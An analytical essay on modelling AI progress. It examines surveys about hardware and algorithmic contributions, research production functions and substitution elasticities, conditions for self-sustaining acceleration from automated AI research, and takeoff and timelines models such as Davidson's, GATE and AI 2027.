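Medians from different groups can add up to more than the 50% limit even if every respondent is coherent. For example, half of all researchers might credit hardware with all progress and answer 46% and 0%, while the other half credit algorithms and answer 0% and 50%. If the group asked about hardware happens to contain slightly more of the first camp, and the group asked about algorithms slightly more of the second, the medians are 46% and 50%, which add up to 96%. Two such camps would also produce many answers of 0%, as in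 the 2023 survey, but hardly any of 100%.

Means don't have this problem. If each person's two answers add up to at most 50%, so do the population's two means, and because people were assigned to groups at random, each group's mean estimates the population's. Comparing means is therefore a fairer test than comparing medians. The best test uses people who answered both parts. In 2016, the five parts received 333 answers, or about 111 people answering three each. Three in ten of them, or about 33, should have seen both the hardware and the algorithms part. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers to the 2023 survey, so anyone can check how many people who answered both parts gave answers that add up to more than 50%.

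A deeper problem is that AI Impacts let respondents define progress themselves, telling them to use the concept as they naturally conceive of it. Someone might think that the last part of a decade's gains in effective compute mattered most, because systems became useful only near the end. Suppose hardware and algorithms contribute equally to effective compute, and AI progress is proportional to the gain in log effective compute raised to the power 2.4. Halving algorithmic progress then leaves 75% of the gain and 50% of the AI progress, while the slower fall in hardware cost leaves 77% of the gain and 53% of the AI progress. The losses are 50% and 47%, very close to the 2016 medians, without assuming that the inputs are complements or that respondents misread the questions. On this view, a respondent who answers 50% twice is coherent, and only the modeller's assumption about the scale of progress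 is wrong.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys added a smaller ambiguity by changing "the last 10 years" to "the last n years" in the hardware part. At 1.3x a year, a 20-fold fall takes a little over eleven years, so respondents may have had a different period in mind than the decade used in the other parts.

### Other surveys on the same inputs

In mid-2022, while AI Impacts was running its second survey, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of five factors had driven progress over the past decade or would do so over the next. These are the shares who strongly agreed:

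| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Compute ranks first for the past decade, as hardware did in the 2022 AI Impacts survey, but algorithms rank last, although they were near the top in that survey. The surveys measure different things, since a person can strongly agree about every factor without implying any weights. A modeller can learn more from the change between the columns, which shows that respondents expected compute to matter less in future and algorithms to matter more. Sensitivities taken from the past decade may therefore not suit a forecast of the next one, even if the answers were flawless.

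The same survey helps explain why researcher effort ranked so low. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents about their most significant projects, and 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to success, against 52% for large amounts of compute. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people, and only about a fifth would first buy compute. Yet only about a third strongly agreed that more researchers in the field had driven past progress, against 59% for more compute. Talented colleagues may be essential to a project even if an additional researcher adds little to a large field, and halving the number of researchers concerns what additional researchers contribute to the field.

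Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked experts about unlimited compute instead of halved inputs. Gelles and colleagues report that most respondents expected it to increase progress by 50% or more, though the survey had no comparable question about data or talent. With perfect complements and unchanged algorithms, unlimited compute adds nothing, so a large gain is evidence against strict complements unless the extra compute would also help researchers find better algorithms. But a limited gain would be equally hard to reconcile with the weighted sum, where an unlimited input brings unlimited progress. An answer such as "50% more" fits best if compute is one of several bottlenecks and another limits progress soon after compute stops doing so.

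In an earlier survey, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts what might contribute most to human-level AI. Some algorithmic approaches ranked highest, followed by computing hardware and then data. A ranking like this can't distinguish the models because it doesn't show how one input's contribution would change if another were missing.

### Questions that would separate the explanations

A better survey would first define a unit of progress. It could ask respondents which past year's best AI systems would match the best that the imagined world has today. If they name the systems of five years ago, the imagined world is missing half of the past decade's progress. This unit doesn't depend on whether a respondent thinks the most recent gains were the most valuable, so it avoids most of the problems caused by leaving progress undefined.

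The wording also has to settle what happens to algorithms when hardware changes. A first question could read: "Over the past ten years, the cost of computing fell 20-fold. Imagine that it had fallen 4.5-fold, but that researchers had still found every algorithm they actually found, at the same time. The best AI systems of which past year would today's best systems match?" The figure of 4.5 is the square root of 20, so the fall is exactly half as far on a log scale. A second question would let researchers find only what slower hardware allowed, and a third would have the cost fall 400-fold, twice as far, with the same algorithms as in reality. The models predict these changes in progress:

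| Imagined decade | Hardware works only through algorithms | Perfect complements | Weighted sum, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware half as far, same algorithms | no change | 50% less | 25% less |
| Hardware half as far, algorithms respond | 54% less | 50% less | 25% less |
| Hardware twice as far, same algorithms | no change | no change | 50% more |
| Both inputs half as far | 50% less | 50% less | 50% less |

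Each of the three models predicts a different answer to the first question. The third question helps identify people who assume proportionality out of habit. Their answer to the first question would match perfect complements, but on the third they would say that doubling the speed of hardware progress doubles AI progress, whereas someone who believes in complements would expect no change. All the models predict the same answer in the last row, so it can be used to check whether a respondent has understood the task. Every respondent would have to answer all four questions, because the method compares each person's answers with one another.

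## How hardware and algorithmic progress drive each other

A survey that asks about hardware and algorithms separately misses their effects on each other. Brundage describes four links. Faster hardware raises the performance a given algorithm can reach, as when graphics processors let researchers train larger networks on more data in a reasonable time. Better software makes more hardware usable, as DistBelief did in 2012 by spreading the training of a neural network over a large computing cluster. Either kind of progress also lets a system do a fixed task faster. Finally, faster hardware allows more experiments, which is the link missing from the effective-compute formula.

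The formula covers the other three, provided the modeller counts only the operations that a training run can actually use.

Hardware and algorithmic progress are also linked because AI systems now do part of the research, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms both let them do more of it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that effective compute grows about 10x a year, and treat AI's contribution to AI research separately, as something that could accelerate growth. They think the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows at what point frictions will slow it.

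### Research as a production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe algorithmic research with a production function, a formula that gives output from inputs:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi}\, F(K, L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $K$ the compute available for experiments, $L$ research labour and $\theta$ a constant that sets the scale. $F$ combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort, and doubling both doubles $F$. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is below 1 if research is hard to do in parallel, for instance because people duplicate each other's work.

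The exponent $\phi$ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If $\phi$ is 1, constant effort improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find, and progress slows unless effort keeps growing.

The simplest choice for $F$ is the Cobb-Douglas function:

$$F = K^{\gamma} L^{1-\gamma}$$

A 1% increase in compute raises research effort by $\gamma$%, and a 1% increase in labour raises it by $(1-\gamma)$%. If a company minimises its costs, $\gamma$ also equals compute's share of its research spending. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that this share is about two-thirds at frontier companies.

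When compute and labour grow at steady rates $g_K$ and $g_L$, and $\phi$ is below 1, algorithmic progress settles at the rate

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\,\bigl[\gamma g_K + (1-\gamma) g_L\bigr]$$

The fraction in front is the *return to research*. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's compute grew by 0.56 OOM a year after late 2022 and its staff by 0.37, while algorithms improved by 0.48. With weights of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, research effort grew by 0.50 OOM a year, so the return is 0.48/0.50, or about 0.96.

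These estimates give a rough answer to the planner's question about slower hardware. In the earlier invented example, the rate of algorithmic progress fell by 0.05 OOM a year when hardware progress slowed by 0.06. With these estimates, it eventually falls by $0.96 \times 0.67 \times 0.06$, or about 0.04 OOM a year. The drop is gradual because experiments take time to fall behind their old trend. If $\lambda$ is 1, about two-thirds of the drop happens within a year, and if $\lambda$ is 0.5, a little over 40% does. All this assumes that companies don't buy extra chips to make up for the slowdown.

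### From an answer to an exponent

Hardly any researcher could state a value for $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, but most can imagine having less compute. Suppose one says that with the same colleagues and a tenth of the compute, algorithms would improve at half their present pace. In the Cobb-Douglas function the pace is proportional to $K^{\gamma\lambda}$, so

$$0.1^{\gamma\lambda} = 0.5, \qquad \gamma\lambda = \frac{\log 0.5}{\log 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

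The answer gives only the product of the two parameters, $\gamma\lambda = 0.3$. If $\lambda$ is 1, then $\gamma$ is 0.3 and the exponent on labour, $(1-\gamma)\lambda$, is 0.7. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, then $\gamma$ is 0.6 and the exponent on labour is 0.2. With a thousand times as much labour, progress would be about 125 times as fast in the first case and about 4 times as fast in the second. A modeller can separate the parameters by also asking how much ten times the compute and ten times the labour together would speed up progress, since that speed-up equals $10^{\lambda}$.

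AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, surveyed AI researchers. The survey's numbers imply exponents of about 0.43 on compute and 0.32 on additional researchers working in parallel. In the formula above, these correspond to $\lambda = 0.75$ and $\gamma = 0.57$. With a tenth of the compute, algorithmic progress would continue at 37% of its original pace.

Cobb-Douglas has another limitation, which is that extra labour can always make up for missing compute. A function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) relaxes this:

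$$F = \bigl[\gamma K^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) L^{\rho}\bigr]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

$K$ and $L$ are now multiples of today's amounts, so $F$ is 1 today. The elasticity $\sigma$ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. At $\sigma = 1$ the function is Cobb-Douglas. Compute and labour are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a fixed amount of compute caps research effort however much labour there is. At $\sigma = 0$ they are perfect complements, as in the previous section.

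The researcher's answer fits any of these elasticities, provided the modeller adjusts $\gamma$. The table shows how much faster algorithms would improve with more labour and the same compute, assuming $\lambda = 1$:

| $\sigma$ | $\gamma$ that fits the answer | 10x labour | 100x labour | 1,000x labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 5x | 38x | 340x | no ceiling |
| 1 | 0.30 | 5x | 25x | 125x | no ceiling |
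| 0.83 | 0.25 | 5x | 20x | 60x | 940x |
| 0.67 | 0.19 | 5x | 13x | 21x | 27x |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 5x | 8.3x | 8.9x | 9x |

The rows agree on tenfold labour because a lab with today's staff and a tenth of the compute is a one-tenth scale copy of a lab with ten times the staff and today's compute. If the small lab works at half today's pace, the large one must work at five times today's pace. The rows diverge beyond tenfold, and at a thousandfold they range from 9x to 340x. Asking researchers how fast they would work with a thousandth of the compute would tell the rows apart, since the predictions range from 0.9% to 34% of today's pace. Frontier researchers had less compute than that about a decade ago, but they worked on different problems and with far fewer colleagues, so their memories would be only a partial guide.

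*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Under Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up from doubling both equals the product of the other two speed-ups. If researchers and compute are complements, it is larger than that product.

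With $\sigma = 0.5$, equal weights and $\lambda = 1$, doubling either input alone gives 1.33x. The two separate gains multiply to 1.78x, while doubling both inputs together gives 2x. Nobody's estimates are precise enough to detect such a small difference. If the question used hundredfold increases instead, the product would be about 4x, compared with 100x for increasing both together.

### Faster labour and faster progress

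AI 2027 uses an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI's help than with human researchers alone. Answers to an optional question in its forecasters' survey suggested a current multiplier of about 1.2x, but the scenario's website listed 1.05x for December 2024.

Replying to a reader's question online, one of the forecasters said that at least two respondents seemed not to have understood the difference between faster labour and faster progress. He thought others had probably underestimated how much of a gain in labour fails to carry over to overall progress. Someone who spends half the working day writing code and half waiting for training runs gets only 80% more done if AI makes the coding ten times faster.

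The reader worried that cutting a 20% speed-up to 5% after seeing the answers might hide a real signal. The concern seems fair, because the forecasters had no fixed rule for the correction. Part of the gap came from different baselines, since the survey compared present work with work done without post-2022 AI systems, while the website figure used a 2023 baseline. The rest was the forecasters' judgement. If 1.2x described labour, a progress multiplier of 1.05x would imply an exponent of 0.27 on labour, not far from the 0.32 above. But if respondents had already allowed for time spent waiting, the correction subtracted that loss a second time.

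The forecaster said he would correct less if respondents had explained how they got from one speed-up to the other. A survey could ask for both numbers. He also expected people outside frontier companies to report larger speed-ups, because their work depends less on compute.

Another ambiguity is what people do with the time they save. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, and tried to measure how much more value they created with AI. With AI, a researcher may spend minutes building an interactive dashboard that would otherwise have taken days, but that adds little value if the dashboard wasn't worth days of work.

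According to Cunningham and colleagues, self-reported gains ranged from 1.4x to 2x in METR's survey, while Anthropic staff reported roughly 4x in an assessment published with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. They think the 4x is very likely too high, and they also mention an influential 2025 experiment in which AI tools reduced engineers' productivity. None of these figures is a rate of algorithmic progress. If the 4x were accurate and applied to all research labour, an exponent of 0.32 would reduce it to about 1.6x.

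In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers discussed what would happen if much more capable AI made cognitive labour abundant. They expected the time needed for experiments to limit progress, but thought that AI could get more out of each experiment by designing it better, removing subtle bugs and stopping unpromising runs early. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2x to 20x and were very uncertain.

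The interviews are compatible with quite different elasticities. The range they give matches a $\sigma$ of around 0.5 in the table, but a thousandfold increase in labour gives 4x even with $\sigma = 1$ if research is hard to do in parallel.

The table and a headcount both omit the quality of researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites a survey of eight AI researchers by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the AI 2027 forecasters. The median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. If that is anywhere near right, a modeller who treats better AI systems only as more workers will underestimate their effect.

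### When AI systems supply the labour

Once an AI system can replace a human researcher, labour depends on compute as well. Whitfill and Wu write it as

$$L = H + \frac{A K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where $H$ is human labour, $K_{\text{inf}}$ the compute for running AI systems and $c$ the compute that one AI researcher takes at the initial level of efficiency. Better algorithms allow more copies to run, and the copies find better algorithms.

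Automating AI research makes algorithmic progress more sensitive to hardware. With the exponents from the AI 2027 survey, cutting compute to a fifth halves the pace of algorithmic progress if people do the research. If AI systems do all of it, the same cut also removes four-fifths of the researchers, and progress slows by a factor of 3.3. A sensitivity measured today will therefore be too low for a future when AI does most of the research.

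Whether the loop can accelerate without any new hardware depends on the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu derive these conditions for explosive growth:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| $\sigma > 1$ | $\phi + \lambda > 1$ |
| $\sigma = 1$ | $\phi + (1-\gamma)\lambda > 1$ |
| $\sigma < 1$ | $\phi > 1$ |

They find the condition for complements fairly implausible because, if it held, a constant number of human researchers would already be enough for an explosion.

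In the estimates for OpenAI, counting only staff as research input gives a return of 1.3 (0.48 divided by 0.37), which implies acceleration. Counting compute as well lowers the return to 0.96, just below the threshold for acceleration. If compute stays fixed and the function is Cobb-Douglas, only labour, which makes up a third of the effort, can grow, so the effective return is 0.32.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures research input by the number of human researchers, and finds that AI software probably improves faster than research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill find that allowing for fixed compute brings all their own estimates of the return to research below 1. They also warn that data from AI companies leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly. Including it would lower the estimated growth of inputs and raise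 the estimated return, so their result is uncertain too.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that the formula for $L$ merges. In its model, research consists of many complementary tasks, and AI can do only some of them. Greater efficiency gives more AI labour per unit of compute, whereas greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI can do half of them. Even if AI labour were unlimited and people moved to the other half, research output could rise only fourfold. If AI could do three-quarters of the tasks, the limit would be sixteenfold. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the human labour bottleneck it describes would exist even if that compute were unlimited.

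### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. The more the companies responded by using more compute per employee, the higher the estimate of $\sigma$. Across 27 company-years they found $\sigma = 2.58$, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

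They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The new estimate was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

The data can't really decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on changes in headcount. A wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had also been constant. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments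 and only 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three.

The first estimate is also uncertain. Calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which is just on the side of complements and statistically compatible with Cobb-Douglas. In their 2026 paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive.

Some researchers have borrowed estimates from other industries instead. Epoch AI pointed to an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that complements this strong would stop a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought puts such estimates between −1.2 and −0.15 for $\rho$, or 0.45 and 0.87 for $\sigma$, and objects to using them for AI research. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas automated research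 could change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise production around the input they have most of.

Forethought argues mainly from how much unlimited labour could speed up progress. With equal weights on compute and labour, the maximum speed-up is 2x if $\sigma$ is 0.5, 4x if it is 0.67 and 32x if it is 0.83. Forethought considers any maximum below 10x implausible, since unlimited researchers could improve every part of the software and learn much more from small experiments. It concludes that $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to $\sigma$ between 0.83 and 1.

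But the ceiling depends just as much on the weights. At $\sigma = 0.83$, it is 940x in the earlier table, where compute has a weight of 0.25, but only 7.6x if compute has a weight of two-thirds, as its share of spending suggests. Someone who accepts both that weight and Forethought's argument about ceilings must assume an elasticity even closer to 1.

The history of the field is also evidence against strong complements, at least for raw compute. Since AlexNet, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by perhaps three or four. If the two had carried equal weight in 2012 and $\sigma$ were 0.7, compute would now be so abundant that cost-minimising companies would spend only about 1% of their research budgets on it. The actual share is probably more than half. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, accepted this objection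 to the simple model but thought it weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

The number of near-frontier experiments has not grown in the same way. Better algorithms don't obviously increase it either, because they make the largest training runs more powerful along with the experiments. Forethought replies that these experiments have become much rarer over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. This is a good point, but some gains appear only at large scale, so growing training runs may have raised measured progress while the number of experiments fell. Researchers may also be able to extrapolate from small experiments, though how well that works is an open question. To help answer it, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing the innovations they find.

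*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses imaginary companies, one of which has the same total compute as a real lab but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a lab with a huge number of very fast AI researchers to make much more. This does not necessarily follow if progress is a CES function of compute and labour. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a weight of two-thirds on compute, a tenth of the labour makes progress four times slower, but ten times the labour makes it only 1.4 times faster. Anyone who rejects the argument on these grounds still has to explain why today's labs happen to be near the point where extra labour stops helping.

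Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating $\sigma$ and ask instead how much each improvement in AI currently adds to research effort. Progress on fixed inputs accelerates if

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capabilities and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ the effect of capabilities on research effort. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's combined capability score and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at about 6.5. With a return to research of 1, each additional point would have to raise research effort by more than 15%. The 4x that Anthropic's staff reported came after a rise of about 16 points, which is 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

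The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. They get a return of 1 by assuming that algorithms improve 3x a year and research effort grows at the same rate. If algorithms instead improve 10x a year, which is Ho's best guess once post-training is included, the return doubles and the threshold falls from the 9% they calculated to about 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

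## The explicit models available and how well they are tested

In 2015 Brundage complained that people arguing about AI progress rarely specified their theories in enough detail for anyone to test the assumptions or extrapolate from them. Surveys typically focused on human-level AI, a concept that some respondents rejected. Technology roadmaps set milestones five, ten and fifteen years ahead, often by intuition. Theories about which jobs machines would take over described what computers could do at one moment and could not represent improvement.

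Several published models now have explicit equations and parameter values, and anyone can change the inputs to some of them online, so lack of detail is no longer the main problem. But most still reduce capability to a single number, such as effective compute or a test score. Brundage wanted to know how separate abilities combine in one system, because a job may need both perception and language. Outsiders can now test the models' assumptions, but few have done so.

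The literature Brundage reviewed gave some grounds for building models. Quantitative technology forecasts had generally done better than qualitative ones, and AI predictions based on models had done better than those based on intuition. Short-term forecasts had also done better than long-term ones, which is less encouraging for models that forecast decades ahead.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it will take AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020 and calls this period *takeoff*. AI at the starting point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. The simplest version of the model is a division:

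$$\text{takeoff time} \approx \frac{\text{gap in effective compute}}{\text{yearly growth of effective compute}}$$

The gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOM, though he finds anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. He expects that if AI did none of the research, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by 0.4 once developers could no longer increase the share of the world's AI chips that they use for one run. The average would be about 0.5, so takeoff would last eight years.

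The full model generates this growth instead of assuming it. Software and hardware each improve through research, following equations like the one for algorithmic research given earlier, in which further gains get harder to find. Research effort $R$ combines many tasks, using the CES function that combined compute and labour earlier:

$$R = \Bigl[\sum_i \beta_i x_i^{\rho}\Bigr]^{1/\rho}$$

where $x_i$ is the work that people or AI systems do on task $i$ and $\beta_i$ is the task's weight. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, so both kinds of research speed up. AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

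Each refinement changes the answer considerably:

| Version of the model | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|
| Simple division | 8 |
| More detailed account of human investment, no AI automation | 12 |
| AI automates research and other work | 5 |
| Median simulation, with the gap limited by the total requirement | 4 |
| Median simulation, with AI research possibly easier to automate | 3 |

The drop from five years to four comes from making two uncertain inputs, the compute requirement and the gap, consistent with each other. If AI that can do every cognitive task needs only 2 OOM more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot be 4 OOM. Ruling out such combinations lowers the median gap in the simulations to about 3.3 OOM. A modeller who took the two medians from separate surveys would miss this effect.

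In 80% of the simulations, takeoff lasts between 0.8 and 12.5 years, assuming that AI can automate all cognitive tasks by 2100. Davidson's own 80% range is wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he adjusted the results by eye to account for some kinds of sudden progress and various delays in training and deployment that the model leaves out. With Cotra's distribution of compute requirements, the model's median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than in her framework. Davidson's model allows more spending, lets AI speed up research, and allows huge amounts of computing for running AI systems to bring full automation forward.

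Past data give some guidance on how investment grows and how research responds to it. Estimates of the size of the gap, the total requirement and the ease of automating research rest mainly on judgement. Davidson describes the evidence on the gap, which comes from biology and machine learning, as weak.

Kannegieter reviewed the report and gave five arguments for later median dates. Davidson encouraged him to publish them, which is a good sign of openness but doesn't show whether he accepted the arguments. A review on the Alignment Forum, where Davidson had posted a summary of his draft, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". The wording suggests that the praise partly reflects a lack of competing models.

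### GATE and its ideal investor

Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* covers similar ground but differs in how it determines spending. Davidson assumes a path for human investment and lets AI add to it. In GATE, a benevolent *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, chooses how much to consume and how much to invest. In simplified notation, the social planner solves

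$$\max \int_0^{\infty} e^{-rt}\,u(c_t)\,dt \quad\text{where}\quad Y_t = c_t + I^{\text{compute}}_t + I^{\text{research}}_t + I^{\text{other}}_t$$

Here $Y$ is economic output, $c$ consumption, $u(c)$ the benefit people get from it, and $r$ the rate at which the social planner discounts the future. Output goes to consumption, computing equipment, research on hardware and software, and other capital.

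Investment increases the stock of effective compute according to the equation given at the start. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used to run AI determines how much work it does on them. *GATE* combines this work with human labour, capital and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land to calculate output. More output allows more investment, which increases effective compute further.

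Users can set the requirement for full automation, the returns to research, the physical limits of hardware efficiency and the cost of expanding production quickly. They can also choose whether workers whose tasks AI takes over move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the labour force for good, but the model has no intermediate option. The model calculates paths for growth, consumption, investment, the share of tasks automated, and the division of compute between training and use.

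Epoch AI gives plausible ranges for the parameters and explains where its presets come from. But the compute needed to automate every task can't be measured directly, because no one has automated them all.

Epoch AI lists several other limitations. The model leaves out the supply and quality of data, the creation of new tasks in the economy, productivity growth unrelated to AI, and how companies compete for chips or research results.

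The social planner also makes the model harder to use for forecasting. In the basic version, it knows exactly how compute will translate into automation, and it counts benefits that no single company could capture. It therefore chooses the best investment under the model's assumptions, which may be far from what companies will do. Two optional additions reduce this difference. One makes the social planner uncertain about how much compute automation needs, and the other makes it ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others.

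Survey forecasts of lower spending could help calibrate these additions, but they would not show which one to use. If experts expect half the investment that the basic version gives, a modeller could match that figure by making investors more uncertain, by letting them ignore more of the wider benefits, or by making it more expensive to build new factories quickly. These changes have different consequences later. Investors who are only uncertain may spend much more after AI passes an early test, whereas those who can't capture the benefits of research still have little reason to fund it.

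### The AI 2027 timelines model and its successor

The AI 2027 scenario came with a separate timelines model for a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do the coding work of AI research better than the best engineers. One of its methods extrapolated METR's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. According to Sarma and colleagues, this horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recent data suggest that its growth may be accelerating.

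The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $T$ months, $n$ doublings take

$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10\,T\,(1 - 0.9^{\,n})$$

The total never exceeds $10T$, however large $n$ is. If $T$ is seven months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than six years. With 5% instead of 10%, it takes almost twelve years.

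The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized this assumption in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing that neither theory nor past data justified the particular curve. Another objection was that the starting horizon hardly matters, which the formula confirms. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long tasks of 167 working hours takes 7.4 doublings, or about 38 months if growth accelerates and 52 if it is steady. A starting horizon a thousand times shorter would add almost six years under steady growth but less than two under accelerating growth. The accelerating forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and only weakly on the present state of AI.

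In their reply, the forecasters acknowledged some mistakes and promised to fix most of them, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They argue for acceleration on the grounds that an AI that can handle a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one. That is a reasonable argument for doublings getting faster at some point, but it doesn't support 10% over 5%, or show that the acceleration has already begun.

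The scenario's dates were also earlier than some of its authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the timeline roughly matched lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when writing began, but that this median had moved later by publication. The team still considered the chosen year close to the most likely one. The most likely year can be well before the median if the distribution has a long tail of later dates, so anyone using the scenario as a central forecast would expect AI too early by the authors' own estimates.

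AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the separate timelines and takeoff models with a single one. In its three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates *research taste* (the judgement of which experiments are worth running), and finally improves itself rapidly. In the model, algorithmic progress depends on how many experiments a developer can run and how well it chooses them. Coding labour and compute determine the number of experiments, and better AI systems increase the coding labour.

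The new model puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumes AI speeds up research less before then. For example, if the remaining research would take six years at the human pace, an average speed-up of 1.5x would cut that to four years, while 1.2x would cut it only to five. As described earlier, researchers' answers about such speed-ups are unreliable, and the old model's forecasters used their judgement to correct them.

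Both models take their starting point and recent trend from time-horizon data. They rely much more on judgement for how quickly doublings speed up, how far AI is from full coding automation and how much research taste will improve. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped build the new model, still disagree, and each presents a separate forecast from it. Readers can use the model to see which inputs they disagree about, which they couldn't learn from the forecast dates alone.

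### A test for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI capabilities could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing equipment, which they call *self-sustaining acceleration*. They don't try to predict a date. Fully automating research wouldn't guarantee this acceleration, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI systems get better at finding them.

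Their model is a diagram with arrows from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity $\varepsilon$, the percentage change in output from 1% more of the input. In the basic version, algorithmic efficiency $A$ affects the rate of new improvements $\dot A$ in two ways, directly and by raising AI capabilities $C$. Multiplying the elasticities along each route and adding the routes gives the condition for acceleration:

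$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

In traditional industries the first term is well below 1. If it were 0.4 for AI (an invented figure), the route through capabilities would have to contribute more than 0.6 to meet the condition. If all kinds of research input are treated as a single quantity of effort, the condition can be rearranged into the product of three terms used earlier. The threshold is then 15% more research effort per point of Epoch AI's capability score, and the current estimate is about 9%.

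The evidence behind these values is very uneven:

| Quantity | Available figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x to 10x a year | Data on trained models, with different definitions |
| Growth in staff at leading companies | 2x to 3x a year | Total headcounts, not just researchers |
| Growth in compute for experiments | 3.3x a year | Growth in all chips, used as a substitute |
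| Share of research spending that pays for running AI systems | None | Authors' assumption that it is small |
| Effect of AI on research productivity | 1.4x to 4x | Workers' own reports |
| Capability gained from better algorithms | Elasticity of 6.5 | Benchmark scores and compute data |
| Effect of AI on economic output | Little so far | Includes a survey of over 5,000 executives |

This model already uses survey answers, but only as evidence of AI's effects. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

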